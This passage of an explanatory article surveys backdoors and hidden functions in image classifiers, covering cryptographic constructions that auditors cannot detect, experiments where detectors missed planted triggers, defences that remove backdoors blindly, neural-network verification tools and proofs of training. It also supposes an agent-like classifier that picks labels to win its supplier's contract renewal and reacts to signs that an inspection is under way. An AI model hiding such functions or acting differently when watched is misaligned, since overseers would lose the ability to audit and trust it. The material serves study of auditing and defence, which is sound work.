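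The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the source of random numbers. The resulting *g*ᵢ look like ordinary draws from a bell curve, except that they follow a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can use the pattern to flip any input's label. An auditor would have to find the direction in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions, and the pattern is too weak to show up in the usual summary statistics.

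Distinguishing such numbers from ordinary random ones is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Earlier work showed that this problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If finding those vectors is hard, no efficient auditor can do meaningfully better than guessing whether a model has the backdoor, even with every weight and all the training data. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found no difference from clean models, but they did not reproduce the hardness proof.

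Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The same change works on every input, so anyone who compares one altered application with its original, including the bank, can learn the change and apply it to any other application.

The other white-box construction concerns networks with one hidden layer of random weights, in which negative values become zero. It relies on sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Here the problem is to tell whether a set of random points comes from

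*N*(0, *I*) or *N*(0, *I* + *θvv*ᵀ).

Points from the first distribution scatter equally in all directions, while points from the second scatter slightly more along a secret direction *v* that involves only a few coordinates. The parameter *θ* sets how much more. The evidence that the two distributions are hard to tell apart comes from the planted clique problem, where the task is to detect whether someone has added a group of mutual acquaintances to a random network of acquaintances. The guarantee is weaker than for signatures, because the auditor's advantage shrinks to zero but may not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

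These theorems also limit tests for robustness. If an efficient test passed honest networks of one of these kinds and failed the backdoored ones, an auditor could use it to tell them apart, which the theorems rule out. So any efficient test that reliably fails the backdoored networks must also fail nearly all the honest ones.

Neither class of model is much like a modern image classifier, in which training changes every layer. Both proofs depend on knowing exactly how the random weights are distributed in a model with no hidden function, and nobody can write down the distribution of a deep network's weights after training.

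### Extensions to ordinary image networks

Two papers from May 2026 try to close this gap. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with an ordinary trained image classifier and change only its final layers. To get a known distribution for comparison, they add random noise to the original weights. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored classifier from this noisy but otherwise clean version is at least as hard as sparse PCA. They argue that a sound detector has to pass the noisy version, since it gave the same label as the original on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images in their tests.

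The experiments covered nine combinations of three network designs and three image sets, with ten pairs of clean and backdoored models for each. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's label more than 93% of the time. On traffic signs, the rate was lower and more erratic, averaging between 61% and 75%. Three published detectors flagged backdoored models more often than clean ones, by an average of 12 percentage points.

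The detectors may have done worse than this figure indicates, because the measure ignores the sign of the difference. In six of the 27 comparisons, the detector flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. With only ten pairs, guessing would often produce differences of 0.1 or 0.2. But one detector reached a difference of 0.50 in two configurations. In one of these, with traffic signs and one design, it flagged five of the ten backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

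Accuracy is a simpler clue. The noise lowered the reference models' accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the backdoor lowered it by 5.9 to 9.1 points in the six convolutional configurations. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could have identified many of these models by testing them on labelled images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers become ever wider and doesn't give a bound for a network of a particular size. The transformers are more worrying because they lost at most 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the loss was 0.2 points and the trigger worked 99.6% of the time.

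In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that the proof's reference model has noise added to its weights, which ordinary training would not produce, so the proof doesn't show that a backdoored classifier looks like a normal one. How much this objection matters depends on whether honest suppliers add such noise. If none do, a factory can reject any file that shows signs of it, and loses nothing when its detector also rejects clean noisy models. If some do, the factory would have to reject their models too, and the theorem applies to it directly.

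Eggen and colleagues create backdoors without adding noise. Any network that separates two classes must contain an internal direction that leads from one to the other, and their method strengthens one that training has already created. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. Across 16 pairs of classes, the trigger made the network classify images from the chosen class as the target class between 85% and 100% of the time. The detector Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors.

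Some of this success had little to do with the backdoor, because the same altered images also fooled the clean networks, at rates from 0% to 96%. With the trigger, one transformer classified cars as trucks 91% of the time when clean and 95% when backdoored. In another case, involving two types of white blood cell, the backdoor raised the rate from 0% to 89%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by up to 9 points in the convolutional networks and up to 3 in the transformers.

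They conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test can detect the change, because trained weights already contain many strong directions. Their claim also assumes that the auditor can't train clean models for comparison. They don't know how strong the change can be before it becomes detectable.

A more general result came in 2024, when Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor in an arbitrary neural network. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. Choudhary and colleagues note that this kind of obfuscation is still impractical. So for the networks that factories use, the available results are a proof with a disputed reference model, a conjecture, and a proof that relies on impractical tools.

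### Do the assumptions still hold?

All these proofs depend on certain problems staying hard to solve, and AI systems have recently become good at attacking such problems. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The next day, CyberScoop interpreted the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

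New attacks on cryptographic schemes threaten the signature theorem least, because it needs only some one-way function to exist and doesn't depend on any individual scheme. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A malicious trainer could choose another scheme, such as one from the post-quantum standards. But if a backdoor already uses a broken scheme, an auditor might be able to forge a signature and trigger it.

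Continuous learning with errors depends on lattices, and Anthropic shared a set of results on lattices with outside cryptographers in November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattices with extra algebraic structure but is far from practical. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case that those are secure. The proof for random Fourier features relies on arbitrary lattices, so the assumption behind it is slightly better supported than before.

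Neither announcement concerns sparse PCA or planted cliques, since internet cryptography doesn't depend on them. But the assumption that these problems are hard is the least secure of the three. Researchers already have algorithms for sparse PCA that are much faster than exhaustive search, though still too slow to be considered efficient. Choudhary and colleagues' construction and the theorem for random one-layer networks both depend on this assumption.

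### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A factory that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo *n*, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the user wants 270 + 580. Instead of asking for this sum directly, the user picks a random number, say 400, and calls the program three times:

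- 270 + 400 = 670
- 580 − 400 = 180
- 670 + 180 = 850

The random number cancels out, so the final answer is correct if all three calls are. Each call is right with probability 0.85, so all three are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. On an average sum, a single direct call does better. But if the program is wrong about 270 + 580, a direct call gives the wrong answer every time, while this procedure still works about 61% of the time. If the user runs the procedure 101 times with fresh random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

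For a classifier, the same idea requires a way to replace one input with several random ones whose labels determine the label of the original. Each random input has to look like an ordinary task input, so that if an attacker has corrupted only rare inputs, these will almost never be among them. This is an advantage over a more familiar defence, which adds random noise to the input and averages the results. An attacker can defeat that defence by corrupting everything close to the chosen input or by using a trigger larger than the noise.

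Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their method works when a task's correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the input. They proved the same for yes-or-no tasks whose correct answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, such as a short decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few of the inputs. These conditions apply to the task, and the classifier can be arbitrarily malicious as long as it is accurate on average. The defender needs only black-box access to it.

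A simple credit-scoring formula might qualify, but nobody has shown that inspecting brackets does, because there is no known way to replace one photograph of a bracket with several random photographs whose labels reveal whether the original bracket was faulty. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually help with real systems. Another way to avoid having to detect hidden functions is to have the supplier prove that it trained the classifier correctly. This proof must include a check on the random numbers.

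### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Judging one suspicious photograph is also easier than searching a whole network for unknown triggers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier task as a game. An attacker picks an honest function *f*, receives a randomly chosen trigger input, and produces a function *f*\* that mislabels the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

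The trigger's random selection matters because an attacker who could choose it might start with a function that already had a quirk at that input and then remove the quirk. The backdoored function would then look like the honest one, and vice versa, so no defender could tell them apart.

A defender with unlimited computing time can almost always succeed if *ε* is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions, but not otherwise. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The condition on *ε* means that rarer backdoors are easier for this defender to catch, although they are harder to find by testing.

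Suppose the defender trains a fresh function on a small sample of inputs labelled by the suspect classifier. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, and the fresh function learns only the normal behaviour. The defender then checks whether the fresh function and the suspect classifier give the current input the same label. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. Using the constants in the proof, if the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails at most about 1.5% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, the same calculation guarantees nothing better than guessing. Large image networks generally have VC dimensions far above 1,000.

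The general version of this defence takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the function class is efficiently learnable from examples. An even faster defence works for decision trees on uniformly random inputs. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of a long chain of tests, so the defender only has to count the tests on the current input's path through the tree.

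If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Image classifiers are in effect circuits, so a malicious supplier could in principle use this result against a factory that screened every photograph. The result doesn't mean that circuits produced by ordinary training are equally hard to defend.

### From backdoors to agents

A bracket classifier that keeps no memory and returns only a label could act like an agent only by choosing labels for their effects. That would be a hidden function, so ruling out agent-like behaviour by inspection seems at least as hard as ruling out backdoors.

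Black-box testing cannot rule out a hidden function in a malicious supplier's classifier. In the signature construction, a rule planted by the trainer chooses the label whenever the input carries a valid signature. That rule could be a small network trained, like the Atari player, to earn rewards, with the reward being renewal of the supplier's contract. Without the key, no efficient choice of test photographs would reveal it.

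The white-box proofs support less. In the random-features construction, the hidden function only flips a label, and the person with the key decides when to use it, so the goal belongs to Snoogle rather than the classifier. Hiding an agent-like classifier's internal estimate of its labels' effects would mean hiding much more than a label flip. The proofs for random-weight networks don't show that anyone could hide such an estimate in those networks, though in theory obfuscation might hide it.

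Ruling out agency can also be easier than ruling out backdoors. Training records showing that the classifier learned only from fixed answers are evidence against agency, but they don't exclude a backdoor, since somebody could have tampered with the random numbers used in training.

The proofs also assume a malicious trainer who holds a secret key. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only during training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, and find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated only in the informal sense of being hard to understand. But an auditor of a network produced by ordinary training may have its whole training history, which a malicious supplier would withhold.

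Finally, the hidden function needs a trigger. Snoogle's customers supply it by submitting altered applications, but an agent-like classifier without an accomplice would have to respond to something that already occurs in its photographs, such as a date stamp or a sign that an inspection is under way. An auditor can come across such a signal too. If it appears in one photograph in 10,000, a test on 50,000 photographs has less than a 1% chance of missing it entirely. Recognising it is harder. With an ordinary error rate of 1%, the test would produce about 500 accidental errors, and the roughly five deliberate ones would not stand out unless the auditor already suspected what the signal was.

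The methods that remove backdoors without finding them would also work here. Where they apply, the final label is essentially the same whatever the supplier put in the classifier, as long as the classifier is accurate on average. A bank with a nearly linear scoring task could therefore use an untrusted classifier without checking whether it contained a backdoor or an agent. The bracket factory can't do this until somebody finds a similar method for photographs.

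## What can be proved about a particular network

The impossibility proofs concern inspection methods that must work on every network a malicious trainer might build. The bracket factory has only one network to check and may be able to prove something about it. Formal verification means proving that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried.

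### A proof for a whole region

Take a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which could be the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Its only inner unit computes

*h* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

where ReLU is the usual name for the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is 2*h* − 1, and the label is "faulty" if the score is positive and "sound" otherwise.

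Suppose an auditor wants to know what the network does when *x*₁ is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x*₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. ReLU raises the negative values to zero, so *h* lies between 0 and 0.3. The score therefore lies between 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. Every score in the region is negative, so the auditor has proved, without running the network on any input, that the label there is always "sound".

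This method, interval arithmetic, never gives a range that is too narrow, but it often gives one that is too wide. For example, we can add a second unit, *k* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.1), and let the score be *k* − *h*. In the same region *k* lies between 0 and 0.4, so interval arithmetic puts the score between 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 and 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. Neither extreme can occur, because *h* and *k* depend on the same difference and rise together. The true range is 0 to 0.1. An auditor using this method could not prove that the score stays below 0.2, even though it does.

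The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose one layer turns two numbers *u* and *v* into *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*, and the next layer adds and subtracts those results and halves them, which gives back *u* and *v*. (Suitable constants can keep every value positive, so that ReLU changes nothing.) If *u* and *v* each have a range 0.1 wide, interval arithmetic gives ranges 0.2 wide for the sum and difference, and also for the recovered *u* and *v*. The ranges are now twice as wide, although the numbers are the same. After ten such pairs of layers, or 20 layers in all, the ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

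### Splitting cases

One remedy is to split the region according to whether each ReLU's input is negative. The example with *h* and *k* then has two cases, depending on the sign of *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If *d* is zero or more, then *h* = *d* and *k* = *d* + 0.1, so the score is exactly 0.1. If *d* is negative, then *h* = 0 and the score is *d* + 0.1, which is between 0 and 0.1. Together the two cases give the exact range. But every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion.

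Solvers therefore try to split as rarely as possible. Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, temporarily allows units' outputs to violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one by one. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex may have to split some units to be sure of finishing, but can avoid this in many cases.

Newer tools also track how each unit depends on the inputs. In the example, *h* is never less than *d* and never more than 0.75(*d* + 0.1), the straight line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends of the range. Since *k* is exactly *d* + 0.1, the score is at most (*d* + 0.1) − *d* = 0.1 and at least 0.25(*d* + 0.1), which is never negative. These bounds give the exact range, 0 to 0.1, without any splitting. In a deep network, the computed range is wider than the true one, so a tool computes bounds, splits a unit if they are too loose, computes new bounds for each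 half, and drops any half that the new bounds settle.

### Is the question decidable?

Rice's theorem seems to suggest that all of this must fail in general. It rules out any method for answering a non-trivial question about what an arbitrary program computes, and "Does this component do only its task?" looks like such a question. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow compares neural networks to the programs in Rice's theorem in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. His comparison is about practice, in that people learn about both mostly by watching inputs and outputs.

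Rice's theorem doesn't cover the bracket classifier. Its proof uses programs that may run forever, and no method can tell in general which programs those are. The classifier always stops after the same number of operations, and it accepts a finite number of possible photographs. Given unlimited time, a computer could run it on all of them and answer any precisely stated question about the outputs, although the full list would be far too long for any real computer. The theorem could become relevant if the supplier also delivered surrounding code with unrestricted loops and memory.

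The obstacle is time, because *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A network can encode 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) gives 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. The expression *a* − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is zero only if *a* is exactly 0 or 1, so it can exclude values in between. A network that adds up such terms has an input with a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

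Fortnow calls NP-completeness a starting point for trying other approaches, since good tools now solve many practical instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest that included a set of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles encoded in this way, each with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100 puzzles.

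### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, many researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. This is stronger than the claim that 3-SAT has no fast algorithm. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent as roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation found by an internal Claude model. Both companies produced versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

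This removes the support for a lower bound on verification time. The competition's encoding uses one inner unit for each condition and two for each variable, so the hypothesis would have implied that the worst networks take exponential time in the number of units to verify. NP-completeness still holds, because it only links the hardest problems in NP to one another. Whether any of them has a fast method is the P versus NP question, which was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

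The new algorithm doesn't help an auditor either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest version tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard practical technique, which records the cause of each failed attempt. Some network verifiers already use this technique.

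### What the tools could verify in 2026

The annual competition shows what verifiers can do with minutes of computing time. Its 2026 edition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and splitting on graphics processors. These are its results on some of the problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property to prove | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
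|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about advice to pilots | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after limited pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after very small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
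| Traffic signs, with weights mostly restricted to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after pixel changes of up to 15 levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tools have improved a lot on the collision networks. When researchers first verified these networks, some rules took days to check and some attempts never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of just under two minutes for each. But these networks are small, with five inputs and 300 inner units.

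A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of their problems. Transformers contain more kinds of curved operation than ReLU networks, and straight-line bounds fit curves badly. The people who set the problems had cut the transformers down to two or three layers, and these smaller networks label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. They had also removed the problems that a simple method could solve, so the failure rate is higher than it would be on a random sample.

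Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. One of the competition's networks for CIFAR-10 labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66% of them, α,β-CROWN can also prove that no change of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each pixel value alters the correct label. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels labels only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. A factory would have to decide how many faulty brackets it was willing to miss to get a proof.

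The tools can also be wrong. A tool that reports a violation has to supply the offending input, which the judges can run. No evidence is required for a report that a property holds, and the judges generally mark such a report wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties held. That may be a real advance, but the judges marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems incorrect. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

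Rounding leaves another gap, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but chips round numbers. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1,000,000,000 + 1 − 1,000,000,000 comes to 0. A malicious supplier could use such errors to build a hidden function that a proof about exact arithmetic would miss. Ladner and colleagues had to use the same software version and type of processor each time to get consistent results on borderline counterexamples. The factory would want a proof about the arithmetic its own chip performs.

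### What an auditor can write down

Before a tool can prove anything, somebody has to state the property in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. The most common choice is local robustness, which says that small changes to a given input *x* don't change the label:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < *δ*.

Here *f* is the classifier, ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is a distance (such as the largest change in any pixel), and *δ* is the limit on that distance. Grese and Pasareanu describe two related properties in *Verification of the learned model*. Targeted robustness rules out one particular mistake, such as labeling a driver with fast reactions "slow". Sensitivity considers changes to one input number at a time.

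A proof of local robustness covers far more images than any test. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image can go up or down by one level or stay the same, the proof covers 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. But the number of possible images has nearly 7,400 digits, so the proof covers a negligible fraction of them, and all the images it covers look like the same photograph. Grese and Pasareanu describe a method for verifying larger regions, which groups training examples with the same label and verifies a ball around the centre of each group. The tool proves only that the network gives one label throughout the ball. We still have to assume that this label is correct everywhere in it.

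Proving local robustness also doesn't rule out the blue-paint backdoor in the bracket factory, because paint changes a few pixels by a large amount. An auditor who suspected paint could instead try to prove that a photograph of a faulty bracket keeps the label "faulty" whatever values the pixels in one corner take, as long as the rest of the photograph stays fixed. If a tool proved this, no paint, sticker or glint in that corner could get that bracket past the inspection. The auditor would need separate proofs for other photographs and positions, and none of these proofs would rule out a trigger spread thinly over the whole image.

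A verifier could also check for some leaks. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language that the competition introduced in 2026, can express properties involving several runs of the same network. An auditor could take two versions of a photograph that differ only where the worker's glove appears, and require the scores to agree to six decimal places. Networks that do only their task would often fail this test, since almost any change to a photograph shifts the scores a little. The auditor could round the logged scores before comparing them, which would also reduce how much information they can leak.

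In each case the auditor has to think of the suspicion first. Proving that a classifier does nothing else would require a formula that covers every possible suspicion. The strict standard for leaks is that brackets in the same condition always produce the same output. Stating this mathematically would require defining "the same condition" in terms of pixels, and a formula that did this could replace the classifier. People train image classifiers because nobody can write such a formula, whether for the condition of a bracket or for "is a cat".

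### A second network as the specification

One way around this is to use a second network to define the terms in the statement being proved. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) for an Audi network that uses images of the road to suggest where the car should go next. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left". Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a constraint on millions of pixels, so they trained a small network to recognise it from labelled examples.

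The small network takes its input from one of the last layers of the Audi network. This also makes the analysis small enough to run, because the tool has to analyse only the layers after that one. The tool checks whether any values in that layer would make the small network output "bends right" while the Audi network suggests far left. If none would, the statement holds, provided the small network is always correct.

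Most statements are impossible to prove if the chosen layer can take every conceivable value, so Cheng and colleagues allowed only values within the ranges that occurred on the training images, and also limited the differences between neighbouring units. The proof therefore needs a monitor that runs in the car and raises a warning whenever the values leave those ranges. The guarantee is also only probabilistic, because the small network makes mistakes. If *γ* is the share of all images in which the road bends right but the small network misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − *γ*. For example, if 20% of images show a right-hand bend and the small network misses 1% of those, *γ* is 0.2% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.8%.

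Under these conditions they proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspected the network itself was at fault. For some properties, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the small network did barely better than chance, apparently because the Audi network had already discarded that information.

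The other option is to generate the classifier's input images with a second learned network. Several of the competition's problem sets do this. In one, a generator draws a view of a car ahead from five numbers, one for the car's distance and four for the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The tool can then search five dimensions instead of thousands. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and finding violations in twelve. Such a proof covers exactly the pictures the generator can draw.

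Both methods are better suited to checking the task than to finding hidden functions. A generator trained on ordinary brackets is unlikely to draw blue paint, so a proof based on it would probably leave out the images that could trigger a hidden function. Cheng and colleagues' monitor might catch a trigger that pushed a unit outside its usual range, but a malicious supplier who knew about the monitor could train the network to keep its units within their usual ranges.

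### Proofs of overall accuracy

Robustness proofs each cover one region of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) instead proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all its inputs. The models were very small transformers trained to return the largest number in a list.

For a task this small, running the model on every list proves how accurate it is. If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. The aim is to find a proof that takes much less computing by understanding how the model works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, in which a program *V*(*θ*, *E*) takes the weights *θ* and a human explanation *E* of what they do, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still valid but too low to be useful.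 A good explanation gives a higher bound or a shorter proof, so the result also measures how well somebody has understood the model.

Of the methods in this area, this one comes closest to addressing "nothing else", because the program must allow for everything the explanation leaves out. If a hidden function changed many answers, no valid proof could guarantee high accuracy. But such a guarantee doesn't rule out a hidden function that changes only a few answers. In the example with 17 million lists, a guarantee of 99.9% accuracy leaves nearly 17,000 lists on which the model might do anything.

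Real weights never match an explanation exactly, and the leftover differences, which look like noise, also limit the method. The proof has to assume that all these differences push the answer in the worst direction at once, and the worst cases build up from one part of the model to the next. Gross and colleagues call this the key obstacle to shorter proofs. They suggest replacing some worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, but a malicious trainer's network need not be typical. Their models had a single layer and lacked parts that most practical networks have, so a compact proof for a bracket classifier is a long way off.

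### Proofs of where a network came from

The factory could also ask the supplier to prove how it made the network. The supplier would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data and the training program, which prevents it from changing either later. It would then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that running the program on the data produces the delivered weights, without revealing the data or the weights.

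Such a proof would show that nobody had edited the weights after training or secretly added a training step. It would also support the supplier's claim that the classifier learned only from fixed answers, which is the best argument that it isn't an agent.

A proof of training would not show that the data are clean. If a hundred of the training photographs show faulty brackets with a dab of blue paint and are labelled "sound", a network trained honestly on them will learn the backdoor, and the proof will still be valid. Somebody the factory trusts still has to inspect the data or supply them.

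The random numbers used in training must also be checked. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the photographs in random order, and a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors by manipulating this randomness alone. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that even the order of clean training examples can be enough to introduce one. A proof that the program ran correctly on *some* random numbers therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor planted through the choice of those numbers. To prevent this, both sides can choose the numbers together. The supplier fixes its data and program and commits to a secret number, the factory replies with a number of its own, and an agreed generator expands the combination into all the random numbers that training needs. Neither side can steer the result, as long as the supplier can't secretly restart the process when it dislikes the outcome.

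Proving how a network was trained is slow. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced zero-knowledge proofs for the training of an image network with 10 million parameters. Each training step used 16 images and took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving a single pass through 50,000 photographs, which takes 3,125 steps, would take about a month. Checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second. If the supplier started from a large network that somebody else had trained, a full proof would have to cover that earlier training too, which would take far longer.

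Repeating the training and comparing the results takes less computation. The comparison is difficult because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. In 2025 Arun and colleagues described a system called Verde that fixes the order of the operations and gives the same job to several providers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that one. The method needs at least one honest provider, and the providers have to see the data.

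The cryptographic proofs also rely on hardness assumptions. Some of the proofs use elliptic curves, and the public can't yet tell whether the unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect those.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the world, as well as the network itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world it acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The model can include probabilities, so the guarantee may be that the chance of harm is below some figure.

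For the bracket factory, the model would describe the camera, the belt, the arm and the ways steel cracks. The specification might allow one faulty bracket in a million to reach a customer. People would no longer need to trust whoever built the system or found the proof, since a short, well-understood program can check the proof. The assumptions would also be written down, so critics could challenge them.

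In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols. It applies to a real system, such as a factory, only to the extent that the model of that system is accurate, and no proof can establish that. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most, such as an AI system helping to design a pathogen, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions either. Even with a good proof about a machine, people would have to physically inspect the machine repeatedly to make sure it still matched the model. He also doubts that progress in AI will remove these difficulties in time.

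AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Two researchers built Vibecheck, a network verifier, in two months with an AI coding tool, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It wasn't among the seven tools listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). But Dickson objects mainly to the models, and faster proofs don't make a model more accurate. Cheng and colleagues had the same difficulty on a small scale when they had to define a bend in the road.

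His objection has less force for a component with a narrow interface than for an AI system that gives advice on biology. A factory needn't model the whole world to prove something useful, and for some properties it needn't model the classifier either. For example, it could try to prove that the arm never moves while the guard door is open, whatever label the classifier returns. That proof would hold even if the classifier had a backdoor or acted like an agent. It would still depend on a working door sensor, and it could not show that the brackets on the belt are free of defects, since that depends on the classifier choosing the right label.

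## Experiments in which classifiers did a second task

Researchers have run experiments in which image classifiers performed a second task, and none of these experiments required cryptography. In some, the second ability arose by accident during training. In others, the trainer planted it or a user added it to the finished classifier.

### Abilities that arise by accident

The gender classifier whose inner layer revealed people's identities was one of several networks that Song and Shmatikov tested. They call the effect overlearning. Another of their networks learned to tell men from women from about 23,000 photographs, and it classified about 90% of new faces correctly. Its last inner layer reduces each photograph to 64 numbers. A separate network, trained to predict race from those numbers, was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common group. A third classifier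 learned only to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but 31% of the time its inner layer revealed which of 365 kinds of scene a photograph showed, compared with about 1% for guessing.

To check whether the race information came from differences between the groups in the training photographs, Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. The second network still predicted race with 61% to 62% accuracy. So an auditor can't rule out an ability by confirming that the training data contain no examples of it. A bracket classifier might distinguish gloves even if no gloves appeared in its training photographs.

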